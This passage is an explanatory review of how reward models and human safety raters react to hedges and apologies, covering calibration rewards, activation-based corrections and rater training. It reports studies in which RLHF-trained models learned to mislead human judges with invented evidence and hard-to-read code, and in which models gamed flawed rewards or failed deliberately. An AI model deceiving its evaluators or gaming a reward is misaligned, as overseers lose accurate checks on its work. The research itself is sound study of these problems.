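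The evidence that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration is weaker than Leng and colleagues suggest. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell after ordinary RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, when it answered directly, the error rose in 5 of 6, mostly by small amounts. Some of the improvements probably came from higher accuracy, because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it starts getting more questions right. On one set of math problems, for instance, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% to 74%.

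### Approval without correctness

Training on approval can also make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this by training one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then having people judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

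| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The judges didn't make less effort, since they used the full three minutes on answers from before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it. When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often, so the problem was what the rewards measured rather than reinforcement learning itself.

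The question-answering models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to support them with convincing but invented or selective evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. Its reward came from two simple tests that the researchers chose to imitate how people check code, not from human ratings. A rater who ignored tone completely could still have approved these outputs, so the results don't show that the models won approval by dropping their hedges.

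### Five recent reward models

The best current evidence on hedges comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader at the time, on questions about math, common sense and general knowledge. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they used complete answers. The plain version gave the answer after "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

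Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can answer the questions should rank four kinds of answer in this order:

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A hedge should therefore slightly lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, but never make a right answer score below a wrong one. The reward models often broke this rule. On average, hedging the right answer made them 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong one. The table shows this drop for each model, before and after the researchers' correction. It also shows how often each model scored a wrong answer higher when it was hedged, using results from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

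| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge | Loss after correction | Wrong answer scored higher when hedged | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 37.6% | 48.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 2.9% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 6.1% | 69.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 28.3% | 80.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 2.4% | 47.1% |

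OpenAssistant's DeBERTa lost the least accuracy of the models Zhou and colleagues tested, but it was a weak model to begin with. It scored 26% on RewardBench 2, compared with 70% to 89% for the newer models. Progress in reward models hasn't eliminated the penalty for hedging, since the leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, had the second-largest loss.

Before the correction, most of the models penalized hedges whether or not they could identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it didn't. AllenAI-Llama-8B was one of the exceptions. On a set of questions with especially plausible wrong answers, it scored the hedged version of the wrong answer above the plain version 62.6% of the time.

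These results show that a policy trained with one of these reward models could get a higher reward for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged right one. They don't establish that human raters caused the penalty, since developers may use AI to help choose or label preference data, and Fein and colleagues didn't trace the bias to particular labels.

### Removing the hedge from the score

The correction works inside the reward model. Before producing a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. Fein and colleagues collected these activations for many pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge. They averaged the hedged activations and the plain ones separately, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction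 from the activations, h, of every answer:

corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The term p · h measures how far an answer's activations point in the hedging direction. When α is 1, the correction removes that component entirely.

Suppose a reward model's activations consist of two numbers, one for hedging and one for quality, and the reward is quality minus twice the hedging. A plain answer with hedging 1 and quality 4 scores 2, while an equally good answer with hedging 3 scores −2. The correction sets the hedging number to zero for both answers, so both score 4. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the hedging direction may overlap with useful information, in which case the correction removes some of that information too.

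The correction nearly eliminated the accuracy loss. It also revealed a useful pattern that the penalty had hidden, in which the model's scoring of hedges depended partly on whether it could answer the question. On MMLU, the corrected Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of a right answer 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 33.7% of the time when it hadn't.

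The correction removed the bias, but it didn't produce the ideal ordering or fully train the model to recognize when a hedge is appropriate. The corrected Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged right answer above a plain one about a third of the time, even when it ranked the answers correctly, and it showed almost no preference between hedged and plain wrong answers.

The correction can also remove real information. Fein and colleagues tried a similar one on stated confidence, with answers labelled "low", "medium" or "high". They measured the correlation between the confidence level that earned the most reward and whether the model could answer the question. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, it left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B almost unchanged, so developers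 would have to tune the strength for each reward model.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% with and without the hedging correction, although the formal test ruled out only a drop of five points or more. The benchmark covers safety as well as reasoning and chat, so an unchanged average could hide a change in safety judgments. When the correction changed which answer scored higher, GPT-5.1 rated the new favorite as more uncertain, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4. This suggests that the correction affects more than the one phrase used to build it.

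The correction can also shrink the scale of the rewards. In one Skywork model, it reduced the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. Because the trained model depends on r / β, dividing every reward by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four. A developer who applied the correction without adjusting β could end up with a model that hedged more but had learned less of everything else.

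### When the bias doesn't reach the model

Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected reward. This matters because a biased reward doesn't always produce a model with the same bias. Lamparth and colleagues used Skywork-Llama-8B, with its 27-point penalty for hedging, to train a small Llama model for 600 steps with β at 0.02. Ordinary RLHF didn't change the model's stated confidence or accuracy.

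Three things could explain why the change was less drastic than the worked example implies. The training prompts may have given the model few chances to hedge, and a reward can't reinforce a choice that seldom comes up. Training may also have stopped well before the theoretical optimum. Finally, stated confidence isn't the same as hedging, so the model could have dropped phrases like "I think" without changing the confidence it reported when asked.

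The model did become overconfident when the researchers added a penalty for long answers. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but its accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and didn't change on multiple-choice ones. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. When developers stop a model from exploiting one flaw in the reward, training can push it towards exploiting another. Hedges and caveats may have been easy to cut, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

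Correcting a reward model for hedging could move the bias elsewhere instead of removing it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these two outcomes, because training leads the model to write new answers that the set doesn't represent. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift. They recommend testing each correction on outputs from at least two models optimized with it, and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

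*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Sahoo rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. After 750 steps with β at 0.1, its calibration error had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance. Sahoo notes that the model often corrected the planted answers before training, which may have made it resistant. He measured the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options, so its wording could have changed more than its calibration did.

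### Rewards for honest confidence

If a computer can check the answer, developers can reward honest confidence directly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The model gives an answer and a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. One of the rewards they tested, which Damani and colleagues had proposed, is:

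- 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer
- −c² for a wrong answer

If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its chance of being right, p. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average by stating 70%, but only 0.40 by stating 100% and 0.45 by stating 50%. A reward that makes honesty the best strategy is called a *proper scoring rule*. The highest possible average is p², so the model also earns more by improving its answers.

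Leaving out the extra point for a right answer ruins the second incentive. The reward becomes −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, so an honest model averages −p(1 − p). A model can get a perfect score of zero by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, it did almost exactly that, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every set of questions.

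A reward that gives calibration too much weight can have the same effect, but only on hard questions. With the calibration penalty doubled, the average reward for honest effort is 2p² − p, where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model would score higher on those questions by failing deliberately. The table shows accuracy on questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source material.

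| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and calibration | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled calibration penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Calibration only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The balanced reward preserved accuracy here, and on a set of math problems it produced a well-calibrated model, while rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident one. But training can still go wrong when the incentive is sound. Another reward that should have encouraged both accuracy and honesty cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easier problems in a harder math set.

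Tan and colleagues also analyze a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure should decline. Developers could set a higher threshold for medical advice than for trivia.

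These experiments used small models that stated their confidence as a number. Training a model to use "perhaps" or "I'm not sure" honestly would require deciding what probability each phrase means, and readers disagree about that. The reward scores one confidence value for the whole answer, so it doesn't train the model to help readers decide which sentence to check.

### Where raters still matter

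Models can be trained without human raters on math problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests. This training can't pass on a rater's dislike of hedges, but it can still produce overconfidence. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know", and confident wording doesn't lower the score. Some of the overconfidence in current models may therefore be unrelated to raters.

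Human ratings matter more where no answer key exists, as with personal advice, open-ended writing and many decisions about harm. A rater's reaction to an apology is therefore likely to influence safety training more than training in mathematics. Developers can supplement ratings with written rules or model judges. Raters' reactions don't have to determine how a model behaves, since newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologize less when they refuse, however much apologies were once rewarded.

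A developer can't correct the bias in safety judgments by reusing the calibration reward unchanged. A model could earn a high reward for accurately stating that its weapon instructions have a 90% chance of working, so someone still has to judge whether it should have given the instructions at all.

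## Can training and task design correct the ratings?

Developers can try to make human judgments of harm depend less on wording by training the raters, redesigning the task, or measuring how much a cue such as an apology shifts ratings and correcting for the shift. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from people grading students, employees or machine-written stories, so it may not apply to safety raters.

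### Warning raters about the bias

The easiest remedy is to tell raters in the guideline that hedged answers tend to get unfairly low scores and that an apology doesn't make harmful content safe. Raters who know this might notice their own reaction and discount it. Zhou and colleagues suggest making raters aware of biases such as the one against uncertainty.

*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of research on crowdsourcing, reports that workers become less biased when they know about their possible biases. Personnel psychologists, who call teaching raters about biases *rater error training*, have had more mixed results. In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019), Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud taught one group of psychology students about common biases, such as relying on first impressions. These students learned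 more about biases, but the training alone didn't bring their ratings of an employee's work closer to the experts' ratings. The students who came closest had taken a combined course, which also covered what good performance looks like and how to observe it. Each group had only 15 to 19 students.

Warning raters about errors can also teach them a new way of responding without making their ratings more accurate. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) discusses data from 1980 in which error training had this effect. For example, a rater who hears that most raters are too generous can simply give everyone lower scores, which moves the rater's threshold without improving d′, the measure of how well the rater tells good from bad.

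### Practice with feedback

Raters can learn from a warning that they make mistakes, but they need practice with feedback to see which ones. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested brief versions of both in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. Crowdworkers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written each one. Of these workers, 390 had no training and 1,170 had one of three short trainings. The last two columns are averages over the three kinds of text.

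| Training | Accuracy | Machine texts recognized | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Advice on what to look for | 52% | 39% | 49% |
| Three practice texts with feedback | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| Three practice pairs with feedback | 53% | 50% | 53% |

Only practice on single texts improved accuracy significantly, and the gain wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. This practice raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. It also made them more likely to call any text machine-written. The published averages imply that they mislabeled about 39% of human texts, up from 35% without training. Their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart (d′) rose from about zero to 0.3, while their threshold for calling a text machine-written (c) fell from about 0.37 to 0.15.

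The training changed what people paid attention to. In samples of 150 comments, the share of reasons about form, such as grammar, style and tone, fell from 47% to 33%, while the share about content doubled to 50%. Developers would want the same change in safety raters, but here it did little to improve accuracy.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people with a lot of experience of AI writing can recognize it accurately, which suggests that the skill can be learned. The researchers looked for more such experts among ten professional writers and editors who often used language models. Five passed a short trial, and four of those passed a longer test. Experience and careful selection may therefore improve accuracy more than a few minutes of practice.

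Some projects already select annotators with a qualification task. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 people took one that included a detailed tutorial on finding errors in model outputs, and about 50 qualified. Such a test could still admit raters who are accurate on average but easily swayed by an apology, unless it includes the same content in different wordings.

Practice can change preferences as well as error detection. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare two paths a vehicle could take across a grid. They trained one group to prefer the path with the higher total score and another to prefer the path that fell less short of the best possible choices. Each group of ten people saw a worked example and practiced with feedback. Both groups then followed their rule significantly more closely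 than an untrained group.

When the researchers moved the task to a new game, only training in the total-score rule still had an effect. They suspect the other rule was too tiring to apply while learning the game. Safety raters might likewise find "ignore the apology" easier to apply to new topics than "reward a hedge if the claim is doubtful".

Following the rule didn't guarantee better training data, either. In the original game, the total-score group learned its rule, but reward models trained on its choices performed comparatively poorly. Developers should therefore check both whether raters follow the guideline and how well the model trained on their ratings performs.

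### Learning a shared standard

*Frame-of-reference training* teaches raters a common standard. The trainer explains what each score means, and the raters then score a sample performance and compare their scores with experts' scores. They discuss the differences, and the trainer explains why the performance deserves the experts' score.

This method has the best evidence of any rater training. A 1994 review of earlier experiments found that it improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and found a smaller average improvement of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.50 means a randomly chosen trained rater would be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one about 64% of the time. The training improved some measures of accuracy more than others.

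Practice seems to be an important part of the method. *Rater training*, an experiment that tested the method's components separately, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in which 36 physical therapists learned to grade students' clinical skills. Those who took two 90-minute online sessions agreed with the correct scores more closely than those who only studied the scoring guide, right after training and at a later follow-up.

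Results from medical exams more broadly are less encouraging. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, most of which used frame-of-reference methods to align examiners' scoring. Some found modest improvements in accuracy or consistency, while others found little change or stricter marking. In a 1980 study, examiners who had up to two and a half hours of training didn't agree with each other significantly better two months later.

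Thampy and colleagues found the clearest benefits for borderline performances. This is promising for AI ratings, because a cue is also most likely to change a rater's verdict when the content leaves the rater unsure.

The scored examples could show safety raters that wording doesn't affect the score. The trainer could present the bleach advice in plain, hedged and apologetic versions, all with the same harm score, then a blunt refusal and an apologetic one, both scored as safe. Raters would then see apologies on both safe and harmful answers.

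The method teaches raters to apply the experts' standard, so if apologies also sway the experts, trained raters will agree with the experts more closely and repeat their mistake. The training could also suppress reasonable disagreement about harm, such as the differences between groups of raters described earlier.

### Separate questions and concrete rubrics

A rater who can give only one score may use it to express a dislike of the tone. A form with separate questions about harm, truth and tone lets the rater record that dislike separately. But separate questions aren't enough, since Hosking and colleagues used them and still found that tone affected error reports. They think precise instructions, several examples and a knowledgeable group of annotators could partly solve the problem. A developer could also have different people answer each question, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

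The wording of the questions may matter as much as their number. "How safe does this answer seem?" invites a rater to judge the tone. For the drain advice, a rubric could instead ask:

- Does the answer tell the user to combine substances that react dangerously?
- Does it give enough detail for someone to do so?
- Does it correctly name the danger and say how to avoid it?

An apology or a vague "I'm not sure" doesn't change the answer to any of these questions, but a specific warning about chlorine gas changes the answer to the third.

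Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, took this approach to chatbots that give emotional support. They scored answers from three OpenAI models on six separately defined qualities, including whether the model recognized a crisis and whether it avoided harmful advice. They cite the experiment on apologies and model judges as a reason to avoid a single overall safety judgment. The table shows average scores out of 10.

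| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of all six | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The newer models recognized crises better but were worse at avoiding harmful advice. The weighted total barely changed, so a single score would not have shown either difference. Empathy scores did not differ significantly, although users had complained that newer models had lost their empathy.

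A model judge gave all these scores, and Keeman and Keeman didn't test whether adding apologies would change them. Their study is therefore a good example of separate criteria, but not evidence that such criteria remove the effect of wording. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained annotators applied separate criteria to 60 emotional-support answers, using the same framework as the model judges. They did this to check the judges' scores, so their coding didn't test the effect of wording either.

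The best evidence that instructions can counter a cue also comes from a model. Telling GPT-4o mini to ignore tone sharply reduced the number of harmful answers it missed because of an added apology and refusal. People may find such an instruction harder to follow. A concrete rubric can also miss harms its writers didn't anticipate, so raters need a way to report other problems.

### Judging before reading, and time to check

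*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an AI's output, for example by recording their own judgment first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that, in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that forcing makes automation bias worse. In the hiring experiment described earlier, participants always made their own decision first, but seeing the AI's reasoning still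 made them agree with the AI more.

A safety rater has no recommendation to accept, because the AI's output is what they are judging. The closest equivalent would be to show the rater the prompt alone and ask them to list what would make an answer dangerous. A rater who has written "mixing cleaning products" will probably look for that, however apologetic the answer sounds. But a rater who doesn't know that bleach is dangerous to mix will write nothing useful, and the step adds time to every item. The step should also apply to every answer, so that calling an answer harmful takes no more work than calling it safe.

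Raters also need time and sources. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. A developer can make checking easier by giving raters a reference, such as a list of household chemicals that react dangerously. In the small experiment described earlier, nine people who had reference answers judged hedged and plain answers about equally well. References will probably help raters judge truth more than harm, since raters can't look up whether a chatbot should have answered a borderline request.

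### Planting pairs that differ only in a cue

Draws, Rieger and colleagues warn in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that biases among crowdworkers go unnoticed unless someone specifically checks for them. Ordinary quality checks are designed to catch other problems. For *Play Favorites* (2025), trained annotators scored model outputs, some of which the researchers had deliberately made worse. The researchers removed annotators who repeatedly missed the flaws. Accuracy averaged 91% on a sample that more experienced annotators had also scored. But neither check would identify an annotator who catches obvious flaws and still gives apologetic answers too much credit.

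Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*, propose a more direct check. They would show each worker pairs of items that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a person's race, and calculate:

bias score = average of |label of the original − label of the altered copy|

This method requires no correct label, only the assumption that the two labels should match. To stop workers from recognizing the pairs, Ghai and colleagues suggest placing the two items far apart, paraphrasing them and changing minor details. They hadn't tested the method when they proposed it.

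For cues, the absolute value is a problem because it ignores direction and counts random inconsistency as bias. Suppose a rater sees 100 harmful answers, each once plain and once with an apology that doesn't claim to refuse. The rater gives both versions the same label in 80 pairs, calls only the apologetic version safe in 15, and calls only the plain version safe in 5. The rater's bias towards apologies is then:

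bias = (15 − 5) / 100 = 10 percentage points

margin of error = 1.96 × √(15 + 5 − (15 − 5)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 8.5 points

The true bias could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. If the 20 mismatched pairs had been split evenly, the bias would be zero, but Ghai and colleagues' score would still be 0.20.

This rater probably has some bias, but 100 pairs are too few to measure it well, even though they require 200 judgments. Checking many raters also produces false alarms, since about ten of every 200 unbiased raters would appear biased in one direction or the other by chance. The average across raters is much more precise. With 50 raters who each judged 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points if all judgments were independent and the raters shared the same bias.

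The group average can also improve the estimate for one person. If the average bias is 4 points and raters' true biases typically differ from it by about 3, the best estimate for the rater above is about 6 points, so a developer who used the raw figure of 10 would overcorrect.

A developer can retrain a biased rater, give their labels less weight, or adjust the results. Reweighting works only if other raters are less biased, so it can't remove a bias that all the raters share.

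Developers can correct for this bias by adjusting the ratings. If an apology makes raters 6 percentage points less likely to flag a harmful answer, and one model apologizes in 60% of its harmful answers while another does so in 10%, raters will miss about 3 percentage points more of the first model's harmful answers. The developer can add these back before comparing the models. This adjustment assumes that raters react to apologies in ordinary outputs as they do in the planted pairs.

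Statistical models can make similar adjustments for many raters at once. Mulqueen, Baker and Dismukes (2000), in *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, evaluated a training program with a method of this kind. In its simplest form:

log-odds of a pass = quality of the performance − difficulty of the item − severity of the rater

The last term corrects for raters who are strict about everything, but not for those who are strict only about hedged answers. To correct for them, the developer would need to add a term for each rater's reaction to each cue and estimate it from the planted pairs.

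### Why not remove the cues?

A developer could have a model delete hedges and apologies before raters see an answer. This would keep those cues from affecting the ratings, but it could also remove evidence about whether the answer is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Of its hedged answers, 60% are wrong, compared with 10% of its plain answers. With the hedges removed, raters know only that any answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. They also can't learn what a well-calibrated model's hedges mean, as people can with feedback.

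Deleting a hedge can also change the claim. "This dose is probably safe for adults" becomes "This dose is safe for adults", and a rater might mark the model down for a certainty that its original answer didn't express. If the developer applies the stripped text's rating to the original, honest and dishonest hedging earn the same reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to hedge accurately.

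Removing hedges and apologies before rating makes more sense when raters are judging only what an answer enables someone to do. Some raters could judge weapon instructions without the apology, while others judge truth and usefulness from the full answer. Someone would still have to check that the model that edited the text hadn't removed a real warning.

### Raters who learn to like hedges

Raters told to value uncertainty may start rewarding hedges that convey nothing. In the earlier worked example, raters' slight dislike of hedges cut a model's hedging from 30% of its answers to 5%. If training instead led raters to choose a hedged answer over an equally good plain one 60% of the time, by the same calculation the model would hedge about 96% of its answers, and its hedges would be nearly useless for deciding which answers to check.

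Raters may also change their choices to influence the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment when they believed their answers would train an AI. A rater who thinks chatbots are too confident might therefore prefer hedged answers even when the hedge is unwarranted.

Correcting existing data carries a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues say that swapping labels in preference datasets might reduce overconfidence but could introduce new, unknown biases. For instance, if a developer reversed every choice against a hedged answer, the reward model would learn to prefer even the hedged answers that raters had rejected for being wrong.

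A developer could detect overcorrection by showing raters plain and hedged versions of both right and wrong answers. A rater who judges hedges well will tend to prefer the plain version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one, while an overcorrected rater will prefer the hedged version of both. A test of safety ratings should also include apologetic refusals, because raters who have learned to distrust apologies might start flagging harmless answers.

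### A proposed training sequence

The following sequence of steps is a proposal. No study described here has tested any of them as a way to make human safety raters less sensitive to wording.

| Step | What raters do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Judge planted pairs before hearing about the bias | An untested proposal for crowdworkers |
| 2. Shared standard | Score examples in several wordings and discuss the experts' scores | People grading employees and students |
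| 3. Practice | Judge new answers of known truth and harm, with feedback | Crowdworkers identifying machine text; people comparing paths in a game |
| 4. Warning | Learn that cues can mislead in either direction | Crowdworkers, students and employees, with mixed results |
| 5. Qualification | Pass a test on unfamiliar topics | Annotators of errors in model outputs |
| 6. Follow-up | Judge new planted pairs, mixed into ordinary work | Quality checks with deliberately worsened outputs |

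Some safety raters, including the annotators in the apology experiment, already receive part of this training, but the researchers didn't compare them with untrained raters.

The warning about hedging, apology and hesitation comes late in the training because raters who hear it first may concentrate on those cues before they have learned what to judge instead. This order is a guess that a trial could test. The follow-up matters because raters may be unusually careful just after training.

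A small trial could test the whole sequence. Developers could randomly assign 100 safety raters to the sequence or to the usual guideline, then give each rater 100 planted pairs. If raters vary as much as in the example above, the margin of error for the difference in average bias would be about two percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether training had halved a 6-point bias.
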